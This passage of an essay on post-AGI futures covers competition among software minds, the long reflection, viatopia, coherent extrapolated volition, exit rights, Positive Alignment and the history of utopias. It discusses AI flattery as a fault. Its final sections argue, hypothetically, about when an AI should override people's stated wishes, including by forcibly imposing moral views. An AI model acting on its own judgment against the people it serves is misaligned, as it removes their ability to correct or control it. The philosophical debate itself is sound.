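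So even if most of the possible value is at risk, it doesn't follow that most of each person's possible happiness is. Someone who mainly wants to know how good life could be for herself or her children can accept everything Moorhouse and MacAskill say about galaxies and still look forward to common-sense utopia. But someone who thinks creating happy people matters as much as making existing people happy has reason to be much less satisfied with it.

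### Whether competition would crowd out enjoyment

A society might also lose what it values even if nobody chooses badly, because people who give up enjoyment could multiply faster than those who don't. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen once human minds can run as software and copy themselves.

In the first, software minds start paying specialists to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Those who prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually specialised modules may replace whole minds entirely, and perhaps none of the modules is conscious. Such a society could be immensely rich but have nobody in it who benefits from the wealth.

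In the second, the workers remain conscious but have no time for jokes, music, love or sport. They spend their lives on repetitive drudgery, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They might be able to feel pleasure, but they would rarely have occasion to.

Bostrom takes this seriously because people enjoy what helped their ancestors reproduce, and those pleasures may not help anyone compete in future. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Human children take many years to grow up, but a population of software minds might double in days. If nobody limited copying, the population would grow until each copy could barely afford to keep running. Any copy that spent money on a concert would have less to spend on making more copies.

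Even a small disadvantage in growth compounds. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends more on holidays and parties and grows by 2 per cent. After a century the second group has about 27 per cent of the total wealth, and after a thousand years it has about one part in 17,000. If growth could continue that long, the second group would be about 400 million times richer than when it started, so its members might not care about their share. But matter and energy are limited. Bostrom points out that even if people who enjoy life survive in undiminished numbers, their rivals could use up resources that could have supported many more such people.

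Bostrom doubts that the need to impress others would do much to preserve enjoyment. Peacocks grow extravagant tails to show that they are healthy, and some human art and humour may have a similar origin. But software minds needn't attract mates, and they could prove their abilities by letting an auditor inspect their code. Even if they did show off, Bostrom says, the display might be worthless in itself, more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

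Successful alignment wouldn't remove the threat. An AI that faithfully serves someone who wants growth above everything else will pursue growth. In his 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", Carlsmith distinguishes between the competitiveness of human workers and the competitiveness of human values. He is confident that people will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Their values might still compete, because AI systems could do the work for them and give them the proceeds.

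The hopeful argument is that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. Suppose one person wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives and another wants to fill them with paperclips. Both can gather resources the same way and use them differently at the end. If racing would waste resources that both want, they also have a reason to agree to slow down.

Carlsmith worries about rivals he calls locusts, who want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy them without giving it up. She also couldn't bargain with the locusts to stop the waste, because they like it. People who refuse to lie or exploit others, or who have to protect fragile human bodies, might be at a similar disadvantage.

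The loss depends partly on whether a star system is easier to defend than to conquer. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier, and so expected locusts to reduce the possible value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are about the nature of space warfare, which nobody has experienced.

It is also uncertain how bleak a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would have experiences. Competition has produced good things before, including human friendship and curiosity. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* discusses how human values might survive among many competing AIs.

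A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* replies that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need curiosity or a love of play, because it could work out when exploring or playing would be useful. The commenter also thinks an alliance kept up for advantage isn't real friendship. Both points seem right, and they suggest that competition could preserve behaviour that looks like ours while removing the enjoyment and affection that make it worth preserving.

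Bostrom doubts that a free market would prevent this. Property rights might fail, and some people who enjoy life might gradually lose the taste for it or have children who lack it. Even if millions of people wanted enjoyment to survive, each might leave others to pay for it. He suggests taxing the extreme forms of outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. But if only one country did this, less scrupulous countries would grow faster. He therefore thinks only a singleton could control the process. A singleton in his sense could be a democratic world government or a moral code that everyone shares and enforces, as well as a single ruler.

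Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on locust-like competition, but he finds the means frightening. Authorities might have to stop people from creating certain minds or settling certain places, and they could easily become tyrannical or prevent anything new from happening. Neither he nor Bostrom claims to know that unrestrained competition would destroy what we value, though Bostrom says we have no good grounds for assuming it won't.

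Robin Hanson is more willing to let competition continue. In *Earth A Status Report*, he accepts that it will keep changing his descendants, "including as needed their values". He is grateful to live in a world that suits him well enough that he often gets what he wants. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* traces the wish to protect shared values from competition back to the habits of small foraging bands.

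He may be right about where the wish comes from, but its origin doesn't make it mistaken. Competition happened to produce creatures who can be grateful for their lives, and it might next produce creatures who lack that ability. Bostrom asks us to imagine a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than we are, but the outcome would still be a disaster.

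## Whether to choose a good future now or keep the choice open

Anyone who fears that competition will wear away what people value has a reason to fix those values in place while people still can. But they could fix the wrong ones and cause lock-in, a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change. According to Infobae's *La historia de las utopías en la ficción* (2026), Nozick imagined cavemen meeting to work out the best possible society for all time and then setting out to create it. He asked whether any of the reasons we smile at them also apply to us.

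In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that later generations found their mistakes obvious. He expects our own designs to look just as bad one day. If he is right, people should put off permanent choices until they know more, but they may lose the chance to choose while they wait.

Suppose people must either fill the future with pure bliss or fill it with love, knowledge and achievement. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.1. They are 60 per cent sure which is right, so choosing now has an expected value of (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.64. If a century of thought would make them 90 per cent sure, choosing then would have an expected value of 0.91. Waiting is better as long as the risk of losing everything in the meantime is below about 30 per cent. But if the century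 would only make them 65 per cent sure, that risk has to be below about 7 per cent. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much people would learn and how likely they would be to lose everything first.

### A long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. People needn't live austerely in the meantime. Curing a disease rules out very few future choices, and someone who reversibly raises her own mood doesn't commit anyone else to that choice, but turning a galaxy into hedonium is much harder to undo.

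A long reflection would keep far better experience possible, but some people would need to have such experience before it ended. Philosophers who have never felt more than ordinary happiness are badly placed to judge what greater happiness is worth, so volunteers would have to try new states of mind and report back. If the authorities banned these trials for fear of changing people's values, people would debate the question without the most important evidence.

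*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out a paradox in the plan. To make itself safe, humanity would probably have to make large, irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and the use of AI, which are the decisions it wanted to reflect on first. People can avoid part of the paradox by choosing whichever option is easier to reverse. For example, they could ban settling other stars, because they can lift a ban later but can't call settlers back. The rest of the paradox is harder to avoid, because a government strong enough to enforce that ban everywhere might also be too strong for anyone to remove.

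The reflection might also never end. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether pleasure is the only good, and still disagree. Advanced AI might settle the matter, or it might find better arguments for every side. Nobody knows who would have the authority to end the debate. If there were always more to consider, people might make small, reversible improvements but never attempt the larger ones. A deadline would prevent that, but it would also force people to choose even if they had not learned enough.

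### Viatopia

MacAskill now uses the broader idea of a "viatopia", an intermediate stage that leaves society "on track for a near-best future" without anyone having to specify that future in advance. The long reflection is one version of it. He compares a viatopia to high ground that lost travellers should head for because they can see more from there, even if they don't yet know where to go.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which means picking an ideal society and aiming for it, and with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He has some sympathy for the piecemeal approach, but he expects superintelligence to cause many huge problems at once and thinks people will need a way to rank them. For example, they may have to decide whether to speed up AI development to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to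 improve cooperation between countries.

MacAskill describes a viatopia by borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who called things like health and freedom of thought "primary goods" because rational people want them whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests practical steps for keeping options open, including preventing anyone from using AI to become an autocrat, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary.

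Institutions set up as temporary can last a long time. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it every year. MacAskill's list also has some tension in it, because he wants to keep options open but wants the institutions that do this to be stable and hard to overturn. If one of those institutions turns out to be a mistake, its stability will make it harder to correct.

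By definition, a viatopia is on track for a near-best future, but a society could have everything on the list and still not be a viatopia. For example, a rich, peaceful society with free debate, where most people are content, might vote every thirty years on whether to permit a safe and extraordinary state of mind. Each time, 60 per cent of the voters, who have never felt it, might say no. Nothing would be locked in, because the next generation would be free to vote differently. But if each generation were as cautious as the last, the state of mind would stay banned, just as if the ban had been locked in. *Why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier description by MacAskill, in which many different moral points of view should be able to flourish in a viatopia. That would help here if it meant that the other 40 per cent could try the state of mind.

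### Working out what people would want if they knew more

AI might do much of the reflecting. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a powerful AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes it, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The AI predicts how people's wishes would change if they had more knowledge, thought more clearly and had grown up further together.
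2. It looks for wishes that most of them would strongly share and few would strongly oppose.
3. It acts only on those, although it needs less agreement to prevent something that people would predictably regret.
4. If it finds too little agreement, it stops and makes the failure obvious. A human "Last Judge" can also veto the result.

Yudkowsky meant this to start a transition to whatever humanity would want next, not to have the AI calculate a final answer and impose it.

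The process could allow experiences that nobody currently asks for. A man who only wants to keep his garden going and beat his brother at backgammon might want far more if he understood what was possible. But the answer depends on what "knew more" means. After feeling an overwhelming bliss, he may want nothing else, like a heroin addict, but after only reading about it, he may still prefer backgammon. The programmers have to decide which of these preferences the AI should predict, and that decision might settle the outcome. Nobody could check the prediction, because the better-informed man doesn't exist.

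Requiring strong agreement protects people from a fanatical minority, but it could rule out most ambitious changes. People disagree deeply about whether bliss is worth having without friendship or contact with reality. If they still disagreed after the AI extrapolated their wishes, the AI might approve only changes that nearly everyone already supports, such as ending hunger and disease.

A decentralised version would give each person an AI that extrapolates only her wishes and bargains with everyone else's AIs. People who wanted an unusual kind of bliss could then trade for the resources to create it without convincing the majority. But an assistant that advises someone every day for years can easily shape the wishes it represents. This version also cannot find mistakes that everyone shares. If each person's AI had refined her wishes in a society that took slavery for granted, the AIs might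 have negotiated a more efficient slave trade. In both versions, someone must still decide whether animals and digital minds count.

### Communities that people can leave

If people can't agree on a good future, different communities could each pursue their own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued for a minimal state that protects property, security and contracts, and lets people form whatever communities they like as long as nobody has to join. The right to leave is the main protection for members, because a community that treats them badly will lose them.

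This arrangement probably gives far better experience the best chance, since the first people to try something new don't need anyone else's consent. A few thousand volunteers could live on gradients of bliss, and everyone else could see whether they still looked after their children. People could also divide space according to their values. One proposal, Stratified Utopia, would reserve Earth and its surroundings for values such as family and sacred places, and leave distant galaxies to people who care about creating as much value as possible. Each group might get about 99 per cent of what it wants, because they mostly want different things. The proposal works less well for people who care about suffering wherever it occurs, because they would object to a cruel society however far away it was.

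The right to leave could exist in law but mean little in practice. A digital mind that depends on its community's computers can leave only if the community hands over the mind's file and somebody outside agrees to run it. Someone travelling to another star may find on arrival that the society she chose has become something else. A community might also greatly improve everyone's mood while removing any wish to leave.

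An outside authority could require the community to restore each member's ordinary feelings for a week every ten years and then ask whether she wanted to return to bliss. That would be better than nothing. But after ten years of it, an ordinary week might feel so terrible that she would agree to anything to end it.

Any such authority has to be stronger than every community, including those with superintelligent AI, and nobody can leave its jurisdiction. It also has to decide when to intervene. Governments already disagree about how far parents may restrict their children's education for religious reasons, and the power to design a child's desires would make such cases much harder. If the authority intervenes too often, it imposes its own values on everyone, but if it intervenes too rarely, it will leave some people trapped.

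### Why some values have to go in early

These proposals try to postpone the choice of values, but people who build AI make some of that choice every time they train a system. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that the usual focus on preventing harm hides value judgments. Few people object when a system refuses to help build a bomb. The same system may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which also reflects a view about what matters, even if nobody wrote that view down.

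They also note that developers often train systems on the answers people prefer, and people may prefer flattery to the truth. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait, because more than a billion people use AI systems each month. If they rely on flattering AI when they reflect, they may choose a worse future even if many options are still open. So a society that wants to reflect well has to build at least honesty into its AI from the start.

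*Positive Alignment* proposes going further and training AI to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. The proposals cover every stage of development:

- Before training, developers would write tests of whether a system supports flourishing, alongside the existing tests for harm.
- They would add good material to the training data as well as removing bad material. It would include ethical traditions from many cultures, so that a system doesn't simply absorb the typical views of AI researchers in San Francisco.
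- They would train systems on explicit principles, some of which the public would help to write, and give them traits such as honesty and curiosity.
- Systems in use would remember people over long periods and could serve their lasting goals as well as their immediate requests.

Users would set those goals themselves. Suppose Ines asks her AI to help her learn the cello and to remind her of that goal whenever she would rather watch television. Because she asked for the reminders, they aren't paternalistic, as they would be if the company had decided that everyone ought to learn an instrument. A user who only wants her instructions followed could choose that instead. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, this plan doesn't assume that all people's ideas of a good life would eventually converge.

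Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among hedonism, desire theory, objective-list theory and perfectionism, the view that a good life consists of exercising human excellences such as courage and practical wisdom. This works as long as the theories have the same practical implications, as they usually do at present. It helps less if Ines asks whether to spend the rest of her life in an experience machine. The AI could give her the arguments and leave the decision to her, but that already gives her autonomy priority over her happiness. This seems a reasonable priority to build in early, because it leaves most other questions open. The drawback is that people may never ask for the best experiences, because they don't know what they are missing.

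The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't claim to offer a full solution. The hope is that good values will make AI systems less prone to faults such as flattery, and the paper compares this to research in which exercises that build people's strengths also reduced psychiatric symptoms. AI systems differ from patients, so the comparison is only a reason to test the idea. The paper also acknowledges a tension between its aims. An AI's values should change as people learn more, but they also have to be firm enough that a malicious user can't argue the system out of them.

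Another reason to describe a good future early is that people need something to work for. Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder argue in *Positive visions for AI* (2024) that hopes for AI have shrunk as AI has come closer, partly because people who work on policy don't want to sound like science-fiction fans. In the essay that annoyed Hanania, Piper asks for a world that people are "actively eager to live in". Few people will feel that way about a list of preserved options. A detailed picture of a good life can inspire people without binding anyone, as long as nobody gains the power to enforce it.

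### Plans for paradise and the people in the way

Attempts to enforce a picture of the ideal society have a bad history. The French socialist Étienne Cabet described an ideal communist society called Icaria in a novel, and in 1849 he founded a colony based on it in Illinois. Within a few years the colonists were collecting possessions, hunting, swearing, smoking and drinking. Infobae reports that Cabet responded by making the rules stricter and demanding a presidential term of four years instead of one.

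Icaria was a small settlement, but in the twentieth century whole countries repeated its mistake. *Why utopias still matter*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, describes that century's social engineering as ending in totalitarianism. Part of the reason is that an enormous goal can make almost any harm seem acceptable. If a plan would make everyone happy forever, locking up ten thousand objectors seems minor by comparison. The planner may also come to blame the objectors for delaying that happiness.

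Salon (2023) applies this objection to the companies building AI, warning that the pursuit of utopia can do great harm to people in its way. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* gives an example of the reasoning from the investor Marc Andreessen, who has written that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". People do die of diseases that better AI might cure. But it is misleading to count those deaths without also counting the ones that haste might cause, because this could make every request for a safety test look like indifference to the sick.

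The objection also applies to people who want to keep the choice open. Somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling space or creating new kinds of mind before the reflection was over. Calling that authority temporary doesn't make it safe. The Bolsheviks promised that their state would eventually wither away, but their party stayed in power for more than seventy years.

Cave thinks utopians should learn from the twentieth century rather than give up because of it. He argues that if AI will transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He wants AI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing. Conditions such as good health and free time seem a safer goal than a finished society, because people can use them in ways no planner has thought of. Others reach similar positions. David Albertson and Jason Blakely's *Utopia for Our Century*, which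 McManus reviews in *Utopia and the socialist imagination* (2026), defends hope without guarantees. According to El Español's *El largo siglo de las utopías* (2026), the philosopher Peter Neumann thinks people can't safely return to utopias after what they led to, but shouldn't resign themselves to the present either.

This is a good answer to the claim that utopian thinking always leads to tyranny. But people can start out humble and change. Cabet began with one-year terms. The colonists stopped him because they could outvote him, and they expelled him in 1856. A ruler whose police and soldiers were obedient AI systems might not have to leave. Cave's kind of utopianism would therefore need rules that restrain its leaders even if they lose their humility.

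### Problems people would rather solve themselves

An AI that never forced anyone to do anything could still leave people with too little to decide. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a vision in which people continue to understand, deliberate and decide for themselves. The vision's supporters would build tutors and tools for thinking instead of AI agents that act on their own, because they believe that making decisions is part of living well and of discovering what is right. But a society limited to tutors and tools would probably take longer to cure its diseases.

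Another idea is that AI should act like a game designer. It would predict how difficult each person wants her goals to be, then arrange the world so that she succeeds if she tries hard enough. This would keep life challenging, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's preference for stable rules over having an AI manage people's lives.

It seems better to ask who bears the burden of the delay. If villagers want to design and build their own footbridge, and are content to walk the long way round until it is finished, the AI can let them, though it should warn them if the bridge is about to collapse. If a child across the river needs a doctor today, the AI should get the doctor there, even if the villagers would have enjoyed working out how to do it themselves.

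The rule is harder to apply to knowledge, because one person's request can affect everybody. Suppose a thousand mathematicians are happily working on a famous problem that an AI has already solved. If the AI reveals the proof to anyone who asks, the least patient mathematician decides for the others. They could agree to keep the proof sealed for fifty years, and the AI could respect that as long as nobody outside the group needed the result. But if an engineer needed it to make a dam safe, her claim should come first.

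Moral questions give an AI more reason to hold back, because its advice could change the values that people are trying to examine. A society that adopted hedonism only because a trusted machine recommended it would have done very little reflecting. But silence can be much worse. If an AI in 1700 had understood why slavery was wrong, it should have said so, even if slaveholders would have preferred to work it out for themselves, because enslaved people were suffering in the meantime. It is much harder to decide whether the AI should also have freed them by force, because any AI with the power to do that could also forcibly impose a mistaken moral view, and the people it overruled might have no way to stop it.
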